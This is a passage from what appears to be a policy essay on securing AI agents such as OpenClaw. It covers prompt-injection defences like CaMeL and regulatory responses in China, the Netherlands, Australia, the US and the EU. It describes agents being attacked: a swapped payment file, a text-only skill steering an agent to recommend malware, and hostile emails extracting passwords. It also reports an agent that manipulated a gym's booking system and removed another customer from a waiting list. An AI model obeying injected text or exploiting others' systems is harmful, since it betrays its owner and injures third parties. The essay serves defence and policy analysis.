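The last request is the only one that a strict version of CaMeL can't handle. The replies and the payment can go ahead if a person confirms one or two facts, which is less work than approving every command. The accountant's email is different because the task is to obey the text. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this type. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same failure in their evaluation of CaMeL and placed it outside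 their threat model. Software that tracks where text came from can't help when the owner has told the agent to obey that text.

These designs therefore turn much of the security problem into a trade-off between security and usefulness. Dongol's proof showed that an agent can be secure even if its model can be deceived, and these designs show that such an agent can also do many useful tasks. Better engineering can recover usefulness lost to crude policies. CaMeL's policies cut the number of banking tasks completed almost in half, and Randori recovered most of that loss within about a year and a half.

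Engineering can't recover all the usefulness that an agent loses under a strict design. The remaining loss depends on how often owners let untrusted text choose the action. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests that allowed this than on requests that named the action. They argue that people typically give agents loosely specified tasks because they delegate to avoid spelling out the details. If so, benchmarks made up mostly of precise requests understate how much usefulness a personal agent would lose under a strict design.

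However, an owner doesn't have to accept the same restrictions for every request. An agent could handle precise requests under strict rules and ask the owner for help only when the text it reads would determine what it does next. The owner would then see a few questions about a payment or a plan instead of dozens about commands. People might answer the few questions more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment tested only questions about commands.

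## What regulators have done, and what each explanation would justify

If agents fail because they are immature, governments can require repairs and give developers time to make them. If the causes are structural, governments must also decide what agents may do after the repairs. Most governments have not yet chosen between these approaches. They have warned people about OpenClaw and similar agents, and rely on general product and AI laws for binding rules.

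### Bans, warnings and advice

In early March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on unnamed sources, some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others allowed installation with prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the national vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance.

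Meanwhile, local governments from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible if the danger depends mostly on what the agent can access, since a startup may survive a leak that would be disastrous for a bank. That reasoning fits the structural explanation, but a government that merely thought OpenClaw too new for banks would impose the same ban. Bloomberg mentions no end date for the ban or condition for lifting it.

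The Dutch data protection authority issued a public warning on February 12, citing the risk of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorized remote access (PPC Land, *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers*). The warning does not prohibit anything. In answers to parliament in April, the Dutch government urged people to keep "experimental" agents such as OpenClaw away from systems that hold private or confidential data (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)*, 2026).

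The most detailed advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also recommend checking an agent's permissions at every action instead of once at start-up, which would prevent some of the errors that auditors later found in OpenClaw. They say a person should approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

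These agencies draw on both explanations. They warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models and can become confused deputies. They use the term "structural risks" more narrowly, mainly for failures that spread between connected agents and tools. They also blame immature standards, and tell organizations to expect unexpected behavior "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". They don't explain which of their restrictions should remain once those mature.

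In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an agent that had manipulated a gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. The directorate advised agents' owners to review what their agents do, especially when it may affect other people, and told businesses to expect agents to find and exploit flaws in their websites. The advice to businesses is sound under either explanation, because a gym cannot control how its customers' agents are built.

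In the United States, the standards institute NIST has begun work on voluntary standards for agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents, and in February its cybersecurity center proposed a project on their identities and permissions. If an agent had its own identity, a mail service could distinguish it from its owner and give it fewer rights. The joint guidance recommends this too.

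### The binding rules and their dates

| EU law | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other main duties | Secure products, and lighter duties for open-source stewards | December 11, 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective software | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
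| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers document their models, and assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk controls and human oversight | Originally August 2, 2026, for most uses |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for most uses. Companies should therefore check whether the original date still applies. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duties under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) started on schedule.

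The Cyber Resilience Act is the law that deals most directly with agents' security, although it never mentions them. It covers software that people download or install and that connects to a device or network. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the one on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

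Most of OpenClaw's advisories would not have triggered this duty even if a company had been selling the software. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers found most of OpenClaw's flaws before any such evidence appeared. An incident can count as severe if it puts malicious code into a product, as happened when attackers got a malicious package into an official release of Cline.

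Prompt injection is a harder case. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which doesn't depend on the vendor's security policy. A commercial agent that follows instructions in a hostile email and gives away its owner's passwords may therefore have a vulnerability under the Act, even if the attack crossed no security boundary that the vendor recognizes.

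From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities if their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Read strictly, this could keep every agent that reads strangers' text off the market, since all current models are somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection. The Commission's July 2026 guidance points to a milder reading. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, some risk may remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently. If the available measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding but authorities are expected to refer to it.

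The Act therefore already includes measures suited to both explanations. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They may also have to change what a product does, which suits dangers that patches can't remove.

Two other rules matter especially for agents. Manufacturers must keep testing their products, and Orrick stresses that repeating the same tests is not enough if new threats have appeared. A vendor that relied on its agent's resistance to last year's prompt injections would probably break this rule. An update can also count as a new product if it significantly changes the security risk. Replacing the agent's model might be such an update, because attack success rates differ widely between models.

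The AI Act applies to agents less directly. The Dutch government's answers to the Tweede Kamer list three ways. An agent used in a listed high-risk area, such as grading students, must meet strict requirements, and it may not be used there if its risks can't be reduced enough. Providers of agents that write to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which may come from a model's autonomy or its ability to operate other software. A personal agent that manages its owner's mailbox would usually not be high-risk, so the AI Act hardly limits the access its owner may give it.

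### Who answers for a free agent, another company's model and a stranger's skill

Suppose someone in the EU downloads OpenClaw for free, connects it to a company's model and installs a free skill by an unknown author. The skill contains only text, which leads the agent to recommend a malicious program. The user runs the program and loses passwords and files.

The OpenClaw Foundation probably counts as an open-source software steward under the Cyber Resilience Act. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as an organization, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use and ensures its viability. According to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent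 that it is involved in developing the software.

These duties start only in December 2027. ENISA's July factsheet lists stewards alongside manufacturers without giving them a later date, but its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes stewards' reporting duties as coming "once applicable". Stewards are also exempt from administrative fines, as heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

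The foundation would become a manufacturer under the Act if it charged for OpenClaw or used the free software to earn money from another product. Donations from OpenAI and others don't make it a manufacturer unless they amount to a price for access. Until it becomes one, the Act doesn't require it to ship the free version with secure default settings, so it can leave the sandbox off.

A company that sells installable software built on OpenClaw is fully responsible for its product, including checking the free components it uses. From December 2027 it will have to ship the product in a secure default configuration, with an exception for products tailor-made for businesses. It would then have trouble justifying a sandbox that is off by default. But software that runs only on the provider's servers generally falls outside the Act, so a company might avoid these duties by offering the same agent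 as an online service.

The model's developer is in a similar position if it offers the model only as an online service. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the product's manufacturer developed it or is responsible for its development. Anthropic supplies both Claude Code and the model behind it, so it is probably responsible for both. When an OpenClaw owner chooses a model from elsewhere, the Act does not cover the model or its combination with OpenClaw, although the AI Act may cover the model.

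The skill's author is the most obvious culprit and the hardest to pursue. Deliberately spreading malware is a crime almost everywhere, but ClawHub let people publish without verifying their identity. The Cyber Resilience Act is of little help because it doesn't cover software that a private individual gives away. A text-only skill may not even count as software. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* explains that the Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The finance skill on ClawHub contained no code, although its instructions steered the agent much as code would have.

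The victim's chances of compensation are also poor. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. Victims can claim for destroyed data that they didn't use for work. However, the directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, and a stolen password doesn't count as damage in itself. Someone who bought an agent built on OpenClaw could sue the seller, even over defects in the free components, but someone who downloaded OpenClaw itself could probably sue only the author of the skill.

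The Dutch government lists unclear responsibility as one of the risks of autonomous agents. The law assigns responsibility to companies that sell a finished product, but it is much less clear about who is responsible when owners assemble an agent from free parts. These owners may also have the least technical protection, because nobody has tested their particular combination of runtime, model and skills.

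### What follows from immaturity

If the failures come mainly from immaturity, the law should make sure developers learn about flaws and fix them. Reporting duties serve this purpose, but the Cyber Resilience Act covers only problems with products on the market, not harm that a company's internal agent does to others. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach four weeks after documenting it, and a similar delay would probably not violate the Act. A separate duty to notify the victims of an agent's actions would close this gap.

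Patch deadlines also make sense. Quick fixes seem feasible, since the OpenClaw maintainers published fixes for the Claw Chain flaws a day after receiving the report. But the rule should also require developers to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, or they will have an incentive to make the narrowest possible fix. OpenClaw's command filter needed further repairs six months after its maintainers had fixed three bugs of the same general kind.

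Audits work only if the auditor doesn't have to accept the vendor's threat model. An audit based on OpenClaw's policy could find no vulnerabilities in an installation even if an attacker could steal its passwords by sending it an email. A regulator could avoid this by specifying a few outcomes that always count as failures, such as a stranger obtaining the owner's credentials.

The immaturity explanation also justifies giving developers time. Banning a product from banks is reasonable while the project is a few months old, but the ban should end on a set date or when the product passes a set test.

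### What follows from structure

The right rule depends on which structural cause is responsible. If the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, a regulator shouldn't accept a warning in the prompt or a filter that catches most attacks as the only protection. The regulator could require manufacturers to assume in their risk assessments that the model has been deceived, and to show what the runtime would still prevent. Manufacturers could meet this requirement without waiting for a better model.

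When many products share a bad design, the obvious remedy is to require safe defaults. Shared sessions should keep each user's data separate, and a rule about files should apply to every tool that can access them. These requirements would place little burden on owners, and developers have already shown that some of them work.

The risk from the access itself justifies stronger measures. A regulator could require agents sold to consumers to follow something like Meta's Rule of Two by default. This would make the agents less useful, though newer designs restore some of that usefulness. Owners could still change the default to take more risk with their own data, but they have a weaker claim to do so when the agent holds other people's data.

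The same reasoning supports liability for deployers, the organizations that put an agent to work. A clinic that connects an agent to its patients' records decides what the agent can access and benefits from that access, while the patients can neither inspect the agent nor refuse it. Making the clinic pay for leaks gives it a reason to limit the agent's access. Liability works less well for private owners, most of whom can't tell whether a shell command is safe and couldn't pay for serious damage. In their case, holding the seller responsible for the default settings makes more sense.

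Some uses might have to stay off-limits for as long as the task requires both dangerous access and untrusted text. On this view, a bank shouldn't let an agent that reads customers' emails make payments from the bank's accounts just because the software has reached version 3.0. It could allow this if a redesign prevented customers' text from determining the payee or the amount.

### Objections to regulation

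One objection is that rules may freeze a young technology, and the strongest example is human approval. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and an automatic classifier did far better. A law requiring a person to approve every command, which would have seemed sensible in early 2026, might have prevented that improvement. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying results, such as preventing the theft of credentials, and leaving the method open. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly does this. The objection applies more to the joint guidance, which relies heavily on human approval, but agencies can revise guidance much faster than parliaments can amend a law.

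Another objection is that legal duties will drive volunteers away from open-source projects. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this concern by not holding people responsible for a product if they contribute code but don't control releases. This excludes nearly all contributors to OpenClaw 2.0. The reporting duty also covers far fewer flaws than people report to OpenClaw's maintainers.

Small organizations have more reason to worry. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that the steward's role is new and raises many questions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, complains that the Commission didn't exempt organizations that give a project only incidental support. The Act defines stewards as providing systematic and sustained support, so these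 organizations should normally fall outside the definition, but a clear statement would have saved them legal costs.

Light regulation of free software also lets the foundation leave risky defaults in place for everyone who downloads OpenClaw. Lawmakers could require safe defaults only from free projects that have full-time staff and very many users. That would affect few volunteers, but someone would have to decide where to set the threshold.

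The objection that rules will move users to unregulated versions is harder to answer. Anyone can copy OpenClaw and change its settings, and a ban on OpenClaw by name would miss products such as MaxClaw, which the Chinese company MiniMax built on OpenClaw. Rules that limit what agents can access are harder to evade than rules that name products. An employer can control what runs on its computers, and a mail service can refuse to let any agent delete a thousand messages at once. The mail service's limit won't protect someone who gives an unregulated agent their own password, because the service may be unable to tell the agent from its owner. But it would protect people who use the official connection, and services could make that the easiest way to connect an agent.

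### Measures that make sense under both explanations

| Measure | If the cause is immaturity | If the cause is structural |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Protect owners until developers fix the bugs | Limit the damage from attacks that no patch prevents |
| Separate identities and short-lived credentials for agents | Make a stolen key less useful | Give a deceived agent less authority to misuse |
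| Incident reports that include the cause | Tell developers what to fix | Reveal failures that return after a fix |
| Audits with an outside threat model | Find ordinary flaws | Test what happens when the model obeys an attacker |
| Patch deadlines | Remove much of the danger | Remove only the ordinary flaws |
| Permanent limits on combining access | Cost usefulness for little lasting benefit | Prevent harm that would otherwise continue |

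The first four measures are worth adopting now, because they don't depend on settling the dispute. Safe defaults probably offer the most protection for the least legal effort. They help owners who never open the settings, and an owner who needs more access can still grant it.

Incident reports could also help settle the dispute. The EU's form for final reports on severe incidents requires the type of threat or the likely root cause. ENISA must publish its first trend report by September 2028, 24 months after the reporting duties start. If the form distinguished attacks that exploited a bug from those that only got the model to use its normal permissions, regulators could check which kind declined as the products aged. The data would still omit most free installations, whose owners have no duty to report.
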